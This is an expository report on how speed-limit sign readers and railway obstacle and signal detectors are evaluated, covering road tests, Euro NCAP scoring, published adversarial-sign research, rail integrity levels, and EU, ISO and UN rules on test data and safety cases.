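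In British road tests published in 2026, three production cars showed the wrong speed limit after 10 to 26 percent of limit changes. The best programs misread about half a percent or less of the pictures in GTSRB. The benchmark scores can still be accurate, because reading the sign is only one of several steps that can fail on the road.

### The European road test

An ISA system can take the limit from a camera, from signals sent by roadside equipment, from an electronic map, or from a combination of these. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out how to test it. A car drives 400 km on public roads, and the testers record how much of that distance it covers with the right limit:

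share correct = distance with the right limit / total distance × 100 percent

To pass, the car must score at least 90 percent overall and at least 80 percent on each of three kinds of road (urban streets, non-urban roads, and motorways or similar roads). Each kind must make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15 percent of the distance must be in darkness. If the result stays within 5 percent over the last 50 km, the testers and the manufacturer can agree to stop after 300 km.

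The requirement covers only favourable conditions. Signs must have the standard design and position, with no significant damage and no leaves, snow or dirt on them. The system need not work in blinding sun, or in fog, heavy rain or snow that makes signs hard to see. Signs must also be in clear view for at least one second. GTSRB has a similar gap, because its makers dropped signs that were in view only briefly. Where a limit depends on the weather or the time of day, a system that can't determine which limit applies may default to the most common case.

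The manufacturer, the testers and the approval authority agree on the route in advance. They must choose it so that the result depends on the system and not on "an extreme route choice". This is fair to the manufacturer, but it makes the route less likely to include the places where systems fail most often.

### Distance compared with images

GTSRB counts every picture equally, whereas the European test weights each error by the length of road it affects. If 100 km of the route is urban, a car can show the wrong limit for 20 km of it and still pass, so it could miss a hundred school zones of 200 metres each. A single long error can also fail the test. If another 100 km is motorway, a car that misses the sign at the end of some roadworks and shows the old limit for the next 21 km falls below the 80 percent required on that kind of road.

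A car can also have the correct speed limit for much of the distance it drives without reading any signs. Stretches under the ordinary national limit count towards the total, and a map is enough to get most of them right. The distance figure therefore measures the whole system, including the map, on a route where the camera may matter only occasionally.

A separate test checks the camera, or whatever replaces it, one sign at a time. The testers choose at least three different signs that show a number, including an electronic one, and place them where the car's map has no record of them. The car must display the right limit within two seconds of passing each sign. The test is meant to ensure that cars recognise temporary signs, such as those at roadworks. A similar test uses at least three signs that imply a limit without stating it. These tests can expose a system that relies entirely on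 its map, but they are far too small to measure an error rate, since three successes in three attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 percent.

Yan, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Experimental Study on the Performance of Motor Vehicles' Intelligent Speed Assist System*, tested one passenger car using a procedure based on the regulation. The car passed, but it recognised the signs later at higher speeds. At 130 km/h a car covers 36 metres every second, so a delay that hardly matters in town can use up much of the distance over which a sign is legible.

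### Three cars on British roads

Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles and rates them for insurers, drove three cars a total of just over 4,500 miles (about 7,200 km) in more than three weeks. Its engineers calculated the share of the distance over which each car showed the correct speed limit, as in the European test, and also checked whether the car showed the correct limit each time it changed. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives both percentages for each car.

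| Car | Right by distance | Right by limit change |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4 | 90.3 |
| Tesla Model Y | almost 98 | 82.6 |
| MG ZS | 91.3 | 74.3 |

All three would clear the 90 percent mark by distance, although Thatcham drove its own routes rather than repeating the official test. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that the engineers ignored delays of up to two seconds, so slow reactions do not explain the lower figures in the last column. An error could be a wrong limit or a missed change.

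The two columns together give some idea of how long the errors lasted. The MG was wrong after 25.7 percent of changes but for only 8.7 percent of the distance. If each wrong stretch began at a change the car got wrong, those stretches averaged about a third of the distance between changes. For the BMW, they averaged about a sixth. Either the cars soon corrected themselves, perhaps at the next sign, or they made most of their mistakes in short zones. The second would be worse for safety, because short zones with a low limit are often there to protect people.

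At these percentages, the number of wrong limits a driver sees depends on how often the limit changes. If it changes every two miles and the car averages 30 miles per hour, there are 15 changes an hour. The MG would then show about four wrong limits an hour, and the BMW about three every two hours.

On the same assumption, and if the three cars shared the mileage equally, each would have met roughly 750 changes. The margin of error on the MG's 74.3 percent would then be about 3 percentage points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences between the cars. But the figures come from one country and a few weeks of driving. Thatcham estimates that the three systems represent 10 percent of those in new cars, so many of the others could perform better or worse.

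An error count also doesn't show how large the errors were, so the car with the fewest errors may not be the one whose errors are least dangerous. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's principal engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that when the Tesla was wrong, it was usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW was much further out.

Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports that all three cars displayed limits that do not exist in British law, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. The low ones may have come from real signs on private land, but 100 mph can only be a mistake. If the cruise control follows the displayed limit, such a reading can make the car brake or accelerate sharply. Al-Ani recommends filtering out any limit that the country doesn't use. This simple fix would not require better image recognition, but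 it would not catch a 30 misread as an 80 in a country that uses both.

Al-Ani also believes that errors like these are why drivers switch the system off. That is plausible, but the road tests measured accuracy, not what drivers do. Manufacturers have had to report to the authorities how far people drive with ISA on and off, and how often they override it. Those data could help test his claim, but they don't include a count of wrong limits.

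### What a better sign reader would change

Finding out directly whether GTSRB scores predict performance on the road would require testing the same programs on the benchmark and in cars. The makers of these three cars do not seem to have published GTSRB scores for them. A better score could have little effect on the road. Suppose a car is wrong after 10 percent of limit changes, and misread digits account for half a percentage point of that. A program that never misread a digit would cut the error rate only to 9.5 percent.

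Thatcham's explanations for the Tesla's errors suggest other causes matter a great deal. The car struggled in the countryside, where its map data were worse, and with LED signs. LEDs often flicker too fast for people to notice, and a camera with a short exposure can catch a sign with some of its lights off. Since this depends on exposure time, a tester would have to film such signs with the same camera the car uses.

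Manufacturers list further causes in their manuals. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* lists illuminated signs, signs high above the road, signs on the back of another vehicle, and signs that stand between the main road and an exit. No set of cropped pictures can reveal the error with exit signs, because a program that correctly reads 60 on one gets full marks even if the car would then wrongly show 60 to a driver who stays on the motorway.

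Kia also mentions errors in the map or the satellite position, and new roads that are not in the map yet. Combining a map with a camera helps when one of them is wrong, but only if the system can identify which one. At an exit, the camera detects the wrong sign and the map is probably right, while at new roadworks the map is out of date and the camera is right, so a rule that always favours the same source fails in one of these cases. Map updates help with permanent changes, but the European rules only require them once a year, and many roadworks last less than a year.

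Road authorities can prevent some of these errors. A recital to the regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021) encourages countries to place speed-limit signs correctly and to mark the start and end of every speed zone clearly. A system's error rate can therefore differ between two countries whose signs look the same, because one country places them more carefully.

A tester could use Kia's list to judge coverage, as researchers use hazard checklists, but it doesn't show how often each condition causes an error. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) gives some idea for bad weather, based on a small experiment with a research system. In about 35 minutes of driving through American roadworks, the system recognised 21 of 39 speed-limit signs (54 percent), raised one false alarm and never reported the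 wrong number. The researchers attribute the misses to unstable predictions in poor visibility, such as rain at night or heavy fog.

The same researchers also tested the system on electronic message boards. It read the correct limit on all three boards that the camera captured clearly, but could not reliably read the four that were blurred or incomplete.

The system missed nearly half the signs, but this did less harm than it might have because roadworks usually have several signs with the same limit. In nine of the ten video clips, the system recognised the limit the first or second time it appeared. This result matters more to a driver than the share of signs missed, but it is very uncertain, since one failure in ten clips is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 percent. The system was tuned to avoid false reports, and a developer could reduce misses by accepting more false reports.

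### Euro NCAP's test

Euro NCAP, an independent organisation that gives new cars safety ratings, had already assessed two of the models Thatcham tested. Its engineers drove each car for 60 miles on mixed roads and then tested it on a track. Autocar reports that they called the speed assistance "adequate" in both the 2024 MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, whose rating also covers the i5. In Thatcham's tests, the MG made more than two and a half times as many errors as the BMW.

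Part of the reason may be that 60 miles is too short. With one change every two miles, a car would meet 30. At Thatcham's rates, the MG would get about 22 right and the BMW about 27, and chance could easily hide that difference.

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2025), which applies from January 2026, requires at least 2,000 km of driving on public roads in several countries, by day and night. A car earns two points if it shows the correct speed limit for more than 80 percent of the distance, and two more if it handles more than 80 percent of events correctly. With one speed-limit change every two miles, 2,000 km would include about 620 changes, enough to distinguish a system that gets 74 percent right from one that gets 83 percent right. If the cars did as well on this longer route as on Thatcham's, the Tesla and the BMW would earn all four points and the MG would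 miss the two for events. Al-Ani would set the minimum at 90 percent of events, which only the BMW reached, by a narrow margin.

The event score counts only the kinds of speed limit that the manufacturer claims its system can handle, while the distance score covers all of them. A manufacturer whose system does badly with limits that apply only in rain could therefore improve its event score by leaving them out of its claims, although it would lose some points because Euro NCAP rewards such abilities separately.

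The scoring also gives more points for acting on the speed limit than for identifying it correctly. Accuracy earns 4 of the 20 points for speed assistance, while a cruise control that adopts the displayed limit earns 8. The manufacturer can decide whether the driver must confirm the new speed. A car that is wrong about the limit at nearly one event in five could in principle earn both sets of points. Drivers can always override the cruise control, but they have to notice the error first.

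### Altered signs on benchmark programs and in production cars

Some researchers test whether programs still recognise signs altered with stickers or printed posters, using patterns that a computer has optimised to confuse a network. People can usually still read the sign. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues published RP2, one of the best-known methods, and showed that it worked against programs trained on public image sets. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported that altered speed-limit signs had consistently misled a commercial system in real driving. Its researchers believed this was the first such success.

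Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three of these methods on four production cars from 2023 and 2024. All three aim to stop a program from detecting a sign at all. Attackers normally have no access to a car's software, so the researchers designed the patterns on two public detectors and hoped the patterns would also work on the cars. They placed stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of an empty car park and drove past them at 5 mph on sunny afternoons.

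Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, giving five pairings of car and sign. The researchers combined these pairings with three methods and two detectors to design on, and drove each of the 30 combinations three times.

| Method | Success on the program it was designed for (percent) | Success on a different program (percent) | Combinations that worked on production cars |
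|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5 | 18.9 | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 60.5 | 46.1 | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 98.8 | 89.8 | 0 of 10 |

The percentages come from the original publications. On average, the methods had worked 51.6 percent of the time on a different program, but they worked in only 6.7 percent of runs on the cars. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, and in those two cases the methods worked every time. The method that had performed best in the laboratory had no effect on any of the cars, though its inventors had once reported a success on an unnamed vehicle.

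All four cars, including the one that failed, recognised every unaltered sign in the same place and light, so ordinary test images would not have revealed that car's weakness. The 6.7 percent isn't an error rate for normal driving, since hardly any signs on the road carry such patterns.

The 28 combinations without any effect offer limited reassurance, because a method that fails in all three runs could still have a success rate of up to 63 percent for that combination. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not calculate the statistical significance of individual combinations. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they get this figure by counting all the sales of five brands. They tested one model from each of four brands, and a brand may well use different systems in different models.

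The slow speed probably made the signs harder to hide. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph and under 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the slow car had about six times as long to recognise each sign. How much this matters depends on what the car does after recognising a sign once.

### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues parked each car in front of a sign, showed the sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved as though the sign were still there. They kept it in memory until they had passed its position, whereas an ordinary tracker typically keeps an object for at most three seconds.

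With such a memory, one successful look at a sign is enough. If a program misses a sign on each look with probability m, and false readings occur on each look with probability f, the chances over n independent looks are

missed sign: mⁿ
false sign: 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose the car gets five looks, and each has a 50 percent chance of missing a sign that is there and a 2 percent chance of detecting one that isn't. With a memory, the car would miss only about 3 percent of signs but report a false one in almost 10 percent of cases. Memory therefore makes missed signs rarer and false signs more common. Two cars with the same network, and so the same benchmark score, could have quite different error rates on the road if only one has a memory. Memory may also help explain the impossible limits in Thatcham's tests, since a single bad reading could stay on the display.

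The formula assumes that each look at a sign is independent of the others. Memory helps little when a program fails on every look, as it may when the sign is badly overexposed.

When Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of earlier studies to allow for memory, some methods that had seemed to work 50 to 90 percent of the time worked 6.6 percent of the time or less. A pattern meant to hide a sign from a car with a memory has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, while one meant to make the car report a false sign has to work only once. The tests on production cars covered only hidden signs, so they don't show how well the same cars would resist false ones.

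Memory can't fully explain the low success rate, though. All six attempts to hide a stop sign from the one car without a memory failed, and the car that did miss a sign had a memory. Differences between the networks probably matter at least as much, because a pattern designed to cause errors in one network often has no effect on another. Wang and colleagues describe memory only as a possible major factor.

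### Drivers as a yardstick

People miss signs too, so a 10 percent error rate does not by itself show that a sign-reading system is worse than a driver. Thatcham compared the cars with the posted limits, not with drivers. A fair comparison would have people drive the same roads and state the current limit after each change, without seeing the car's display. The tests in which people classified GTSRB pictures did not measure how well people keep track of the limit while driving.

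Some measurements of human train drivers exist. By day, for example, they detected a car on the track at a median distance of 300 metres. But comparing drivers with perception systems on single images is unfair, because drivers also use their knowledge of the route. For *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) interviewed eight current and former British rail staff, including drivers, route designers and union safety officers. Two of them explained that a car driver reacts to signals as they appear, whereas a train driver has to know in advance where the signals and level crossings are. Learning a new route takes weeks and sometimes months of riding in the cab, followed by an exam.

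A driver who knows that a signal stands behind the next bridge can look for it while it would still be only a few pixels wide in a camera image. To compare a program with such a driver, a tester should give the program a map of the line and let the driver work on a familiar route. RAIL-BENCH is a more limited test of how well a program finds signals in images without information about where to expect them.

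The interviewees were sceptical about removing drivers but liked the idea of technology that helps drivers read signs and signals. The researchers had found them through ASLEF, the train drivers' union, whose members have an interest in keeping drivers. This is a reason for some caution about their opinions on driverless trains, but it hardly affects what they said about learning a route.

Hunter and colleagues took two possible measures of safety from these conversations: how often trains pass a signal at danger without permission, and how long it takes to detect a signal. Passing a signal at danger is easy to count, but it doesn't always result from failing to see the signal, since a driver can see a red light and still brake too late. Detection time is much closer to what a camera system does, and it is easy to record for a program. For a person, the tester needs a way of telling when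 the driver noticed the signal, such as asking the driver to press a button, and this may make the driver more attentive than usual.

Some accidents would happen even with perfect perception. At Stonehaven in Scotland, a passenger train with a human driver derailed after hitting debris that had come down onto the track. The drain that should have dealt with the problem did not meet the required standard, and a properly built one might have prevented the accident. Hunter and colleagues consider that the shape of the landscape would have made early detection of the debris impractical. A better camera would therefore probably have made little difference.

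### What a trial on trains in service could measure

Obstacles on the track are so rare that even a large trial on ordinary trains provides little evidence of how often a system misses them. If 20 trains each ran 15 hours a day for a year, they would run 109,500 hours in total. At one obstacle per 10,000 hours, as in the earlier example, they would meet about 11. Even if the system detected all of them, its miss rate could still be as high as 24 percent. Someone would also have to notice and record any obstacles the system missed, and on a train with a driver, that would be the driver.

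The same trial would measure false alarms very well. If there were none, the upper bound on their rate would be one in about 36,500 hours. An operator that reports only a long distance without incident has therefore provided good evidence about false alarms, if it counted them, but very weak evidence about missed obstacles. Judging a trial also requires the number of real obstacles, the number missed, and the distance at which the system detected the others.

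Signals are a much better subject for a trial in service. If each train passed one every two minutes, the fleet would pass about 3.3 million in the year. Where the signalling system records what every signal showed, that record can supply the correct answers without annotators. But the trains would pass the same signals repeatedly. If the line had 200 signals, the trial would give very good evidence about those 200 in many kinds of weather and light, but not about signals on another line. That may be enough for a train that only runs on that line.

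## What safety standards and laws ask of test data

A railway that used such a trial, or a benchmark score, to seek approval for driverless trains would have to persuade an assessor who works from published standards and laws. None of the main standards or laws sets a minimum score on an image dataset. They mostly require the manufacturer to show that its test data suit its own system. European rules set a pass mark for speed-limit assistance, but it applies to a drive on real roads.

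### Faults and insufficient performance on the road

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes its scope as systematic faults, such as a programming mistake, and random hardware faults. The standard applies, for example, if a damaged memory chip turns a 50 into an 80 on its way to the display. ISO 21448 covers danger caused by a system that performs insufficiently even though nothing has broken, such as a network that runs exactly as its developers built it but still reads 50 as 80.

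ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For a known hazardous scenario, such as glare on a digit, the developer can collect images and measure how often the system fails. Finding unknown ones takes a wider search, such as long drives on varied roads. GTSRB is poorly suited to both tasks because its images were not chosen by hazard and it excludes rare classes and briefly visible signs. But it can still reveal hazards the developer did not know about. For example, a developer who learned from the winning committee's errors that overexposure can erase a yellow sign could film more overexposed yellow signs.

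UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists topics, called prompts, that the case must address. These include whether the training and test data are acceptable. A manufacturer could cite a GTSRB score in its safety case, but would then have to address the prompts about where the pictures came from and what they leave out.

### A life cycle for datasets

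ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is the road standard that covers data in the most detail. It adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers derive safety requirements for the AI from sources including the definition of its possible inputs, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation.

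*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset as having its own life cycle, with requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Verification checks that the dataset meets its specification, and validation checks that it suits its intended use. If a specification calls for 1,000 night images and the dataset has them, it passes verification. It should still fail validation if all 1,000 show lit stations and the train will run on unlit lines.

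The standard lists properties that a dataset should have, including completeness, representativeness, independence and traceability. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a dataset that is incomplete because it has no night images, although the system is meant to work at night. Independence means that no information leaks between training and test data. It fails if developers put successive video frames in both sets, or if all the data come from the same streets in the same weather. The suggested split of OSDaR23 puts successive frames in both sets. GTSRB's split does not, but all its signs come from the same ten hours of driving.

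Traceability is the hardest property for a public benchmark to achieve. Each requirement on the dataset should link back to a safety requirement on the AI, and forward to a decision about how to build the dataset. The makers of a benchmark can't supply those links because they don't know what product it will help to test. A manufacturer can add the links later by tagging the images and collecting any that are missing. For rare conditions, it would probably have to collect most of the test data itself.

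A dataset can pass every formal check against traceable requirements and still be weak evidence of a low failure rate. Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate their method with one requirement for at least 2,200 frames in a real-world test set, and another for at least 10,000 fully annotated images for training and validating a segmentation network. Both are easy to check, as ISO 26262 demands. RailSem19, with 8,500 images, is too small to meet the second, but a car recording ten frames a second could meet the first in under four minutes on one street. The two requirements are teaching examples, and a real specification would also need requirements on variety.

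### Integrity levels on the railway

Rail engineers start from a tolerable rate of dangerous failures. EN 50126 sets out how to specify and demonstrate reliability, availability, maintainability and safety over the life of a railway system. EN 50129 covers safety-related electronic signalling systems and their safety cases, and EN 50716 covers software. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), an independent assessor must examine the system and its safety case before the applicant can seek safety approval.

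Each safety function gets a tolerable hazard rate, which determines its safety integrity level (SIL). *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) gives the ranges in the table. The last column shows the equivalent average time between dangerous failures of one function in continuous use.

| Level | Tolerable hazard rate per hour | Years between failures |
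|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 |

On the Copenhagen Metro, door management is SIL 3, while the interlocking, which prevents conflicting train routes, is SIL 4.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom contrast these rates with the 80 to 99 percent accuracy that AI models typically aim for. The comparison is loose because the hazard rate also depends on how often the system has to detect or read something. If a train met one obstacle per 10,000 hours, a detector that missed 1 percent of obstacles would be at the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. A program that misread 1 percent of signals would make an error about every three hours on a train that passed a signal every two minutes.

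Reaching the rate in a test would still not be enough for software. Software fails because of design mistakes, not wear, so the rail standards also recommend development techniques for each level. EN 50128, the predecessor of EN 50716, contained little guidance for developers of neural networks. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) reports that the standard mentioned AI only briefly, as a way to predict and correct faults and plan maintenance, and only for SIL 0, the least demanding level.

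The chapter on application data in EN 50128 came closest to a rule for datasets. Application data, such as a map of track equipment, adapt signalling software to a particular station. Developers had to obtain these data correctly from the site and verify the system's behaviour with them. A program can check such a map, for example by proving that its areas connect as they should, but no similar proof can show that 8,500 images include enough crouching track workers.

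EN 50716 appeared in 2023, but Lefebvre Renard and colleagues find that current standards still do not fully address the problems specific to AI. They report that railways use AI only where safety does not depend on it.

A German specification from 2025, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, defines the operational design domain (ODD) for AI in rail and describes how to maintain it. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues illustrate the idea with a factory camera that inspects welds. Its ODD specifies the brightness of the image, a rotation of up to 30 degrees either way, and a shift of up to 5 millimetres, all of which an assessor can measure. For a train, "moderate fog" would need a similarly measurable definition, such as visibility in metres, before anyone could check whether a dataset covers it.

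### The AI Act's data rules

The European Union's AI Act has more explicit rules on data, which the European Commission's *Article 10*, in the version of 27 July 2026, sets out for high-risk systems. Developers must manage the data's origin, the labelling, and the assumptions about what the data measure, and must identify gaps. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. They must also take account of the place and setting in which the system will work. Article 15 adds that the system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and that its provider must declare the accuracy and how it was measured, but neither article gives a numerical threshold.

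Article 10 allows a combination of datasets to meet these criteria. A manufacturer could therefore take some of the daylight pictures from a public benchmark such as GTSRB and use new recordings for the rest, but would still have to explain why the mixture suits the product.

Most of these duties do not apply directly to cars and trains. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. For products covered by Section A, the Act applies alongside the product law. Section B contains the laws on approving motor vehicles and on rail interoperability, and nearly all the high-risk duties apply to these products only if the product law itself imposes them. DATUREX's *Amendment to Directive (EU) 2016/797* reproduces the rail provision, which requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain new rail rules about AI safety components. The Act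 amends vehicle law in a similar way.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that many railway applications are high-risk under the Act and so must meet its stringent requirements. That classification may well be right, but the requirements apply to the maker of an obstacle detector only once the rail rules include them.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act, postponing the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026). The delay has little direct effect on cars and trains, since most of those duties did not apply to them anyway.

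A more important change is a new article that lets EU countries allow real-world tests of AI in Section B products to check whether they meet the Act's requirements, including those on data and accuracy. A country must first adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission. These tests could supply operational evidence that a benchmark lacks, but the vehicle and rail rules on testing still apply.

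The amendments also narrow the term "safety component". AI used only for convenience or for assistance unrelated to safety no longer counts, but AI whose failure would endanger people still does. An obstacle detector is clearly a safety component. A speed-limit reader probably is too if the cruise control follows it, because a wrong reading could make the car accelerate.

Machinery has moved from Section A to Section B, so its AI will also come under product law. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council expect the laws for other Section B products, such as cars and trains, to include such requirements "in due course", but give no date.

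### UN rules on automated driving

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass marks.

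A parallel text, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, requires virtual, track and real-world tests and a safety case for the entire driving task. A sign benchmark could support one small part of that case. The rules do not cover trains or speed-limit displays in cars with human drivers.

The UN regulation on automated driving systems adopted in June was not yet in force in early October 2026, because the treaty behind UN vehicle regulations gives governments six months to object to a new one. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

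### GTSRB and RailSem19 against one requirement

ISO/PAS 8800 and the AI Act both call for representative data, which for a learned perception system means data that represent its ODD. The table compares the two datasets against this requirement for two hypothetical products: a sign reader for all German public roads, by day and night, and an obstacle detector for freight trains on German main lines at up to 120 km/h.

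| Line | GTSRB for the sign reader | RailSem19 for the obstacle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Good: the makers published the recording dates and selection rules | Partial: selection rules published, but enthusiasts shot the 530 source videos |
| Camera | Poor: one model from 2010 | Poor: many different cameras and mounting positions |
| Geography | Partial: the right country, but only about ten hours of driving | Poor: 38 countries, and trams as well as trains |
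| Light | Fails: no night images | Partial: varied weather and seasons, but no count of images for each condition |
| Class list | Fails: 43 of the 70 classes filmed, and no way to answer "other sign" | Poor: few people or vehicles block the rails |
| Label quality | Probably good, but no published audit | Partial: software drafted most pixel labels, and people corrected them |
| Version control | Partial: the two competition stages used different test pictures | Poor: no common test set, so each team makes its own |
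| Licence | Unclear: free to download, but use as product evidence needs checking | Unclear: permission to use a video in a dataset may not extend to product approval |

A manufacturer could address some of these shortcomings with paperwork alone, by keeping the test split unchanged, recording a checksum for every file and asking the owners for permission. It could film the same signs with the old and new cameras to examine the camera problem. For compression, Abbaspour and colleagues advise treating training and test images alike. Online video has usually lost detail through compression that a camera on a train would keep.

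The manufacturer would need new pictures to fill the gaps in lighting and sign classes. It could instead narrow the car's operational design domain (ODD) to daylight and the 43 classes in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), to fit the dataset better. The car would then have to recognise when it had left the ODD, including when it met any other kind of sign, and GTSRB can't test whether it does.

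The image selection for RailSem19 favored switches, platforms and level crossings, which makes the set more complete but less representative of a real journey. This trade-off is a good reason for ISO/PAS 8800 to list completeness and representativeness separately. A manufacturer could use one set rich in rare conditions and another drawn at random from operation.

Broad coverage may also be the wrong aim for train test data. Hunter and colleagues favour an operational domain model, which lists the hazards any system would meet in a given environment. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) goes further, arguing that safety should be assessed route by route because a line's layout hardly changes. On that view, thorough recordings of one freight line would be better evidence for trains on that line than pictures from 38 countries.

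The same paper shows why distance should be listed as a separate requirement. British drivers should be able to see a signal for 4 to 8 seconds before passing it. At 125 mph, or about 55 metres per second, that means 220 to 440 metres. In the paper's test, a detector based on OSDaR23 produced no valid detection on pictures of green British signals at 400 metres. This was a minimal check with signals from another country, so it is weak evidence of how such detectors perform in general. But any rail dataset can be checked against the distance requirement. Neither RailSem19 nor OSDaR23 records what the signals showed.

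### Whether existing standards are enough

Engineers disagree about whether the existing standards can accommodate learned perception. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* proposes tailoring them. Developers decide where ISO 26262 still applies, apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI component, and pass safety requirements down to that component as they would to any other part. The paper's example, a network that estimates how much charge a battery has left, is an easier case than reading signs because engineers can measure the true charge and describe the inputs with a few numbers.

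In rail, Gleirscher and colleagues fit learned components into the existing hazard rates by pairing two channels. If both channels detect an obstacle but disagree about the distance, the system acts on the shorter one. They suggest two differently trained networks as one way to build the pair. An assessor would have to be careful with that option, because two networks trained on RailSem19 would learn the same label policy and might well miss the same things.

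ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its AI components. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under some conditions and hand over to a person on request. Without those error rates, a developer can't work out how many test images are enough, however well the dataset meets the standard's other requirements.

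For rail, *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* cites work by Peleska and others which finds that the European standards offer no concrete pathway for machine learning in autonomous train control. Peleska is also one of the three researchers behind the freight-train design, and the two positions are compatible. In rail today, it seems that a safe design is possible within the existing hazard rates but that the standards don't yet specify what evidence an assessor should accept for it. Road developers have somewhat more guidance, because ISO/PAS 8800 at least specifies what to document about a dataset.

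Lefebvre Renard and colleagues want dedicated AI safety specifications, and point to a more detailed international one, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that is in development. They also propose mathematical certificates of robustness. For a picture x, a network f and a certified distance c, the certificate guarantees that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ smaller than c

An assessor could use this certificate to rule out errors from small changes to a picture, which no finite number of test images can do. But it covers only one picture and small changes to it. Fog or a lorry in front of the sign may alter the picture far more than c allows. And if the network misreads the original picture, the certificate guarantees that it will also misread the versions altered within c.

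## Safety arguments built on benchmark data

A manufacturer that uses image tests in a safety case has to explain why the results support a claim about its own product. Researchers have published methods for building such arguments, with worked examples for signs and trains. Two of the sign examples use GTSRB, but only to demonstrate a technique, not to show that any particular car is safe.

### The six stages of AMLAS

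Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work on a learned component into six stages. Each stage ends with a written argument in which evidence supports smaller claims, and those support a larger one. The team works through the stages alongside development and may return to an earlier stage after a bad result. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for the learned part of a pedestrian emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of evidence in the full output of AMLAS.

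The first step is scoping, in which the team works out which of the whole vehicle's safety requirements the component has to meet. This depends on the rest of the design. For example, the classifier can have a higher error rate if a map or a driver can catch a misread sign, but the team must consider that people tend to trust automation too much.

In the second stage, the team turns these requirements into properties it can measure in the model's output. In one example, a requirement to identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead becomes a rule that the detector's boxes may be at most 10 percent larger than the smallest box that contains the whole person. The requirements have to cover both ordinary performance and robustness (performance on inputs that differ from the training data). They also have to single out dangerous errors, so one figure for accuracy isn't enough. Hawkins and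 colleagues note that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 does less harm than misreading it as 70.

In the third stage, the team writes requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data, then collects separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. The people who collect the verification data look for realistic ways to make the component fail. They must keep this data hidden from the developers, who could otherwise correct errors on individual pictures without fixing the underlying weakness. To illustrate completeness, Hawkins and colleagues combine a system's 43 sign classes with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion. This gives 16,856 combinations, 40 times the number of signs in the GTSRB test. They accept that most practical systems can't cover every combination, but they require the team to identify the gaps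 and explain why they are harmless.

In the fourth stage, the developers train several candidate models, record their decisions and choose one using the internal test data. In the fifth, people sufficiently independent of the developers check the chosen model against every requirement, using the verification data, mathematical proof or both.

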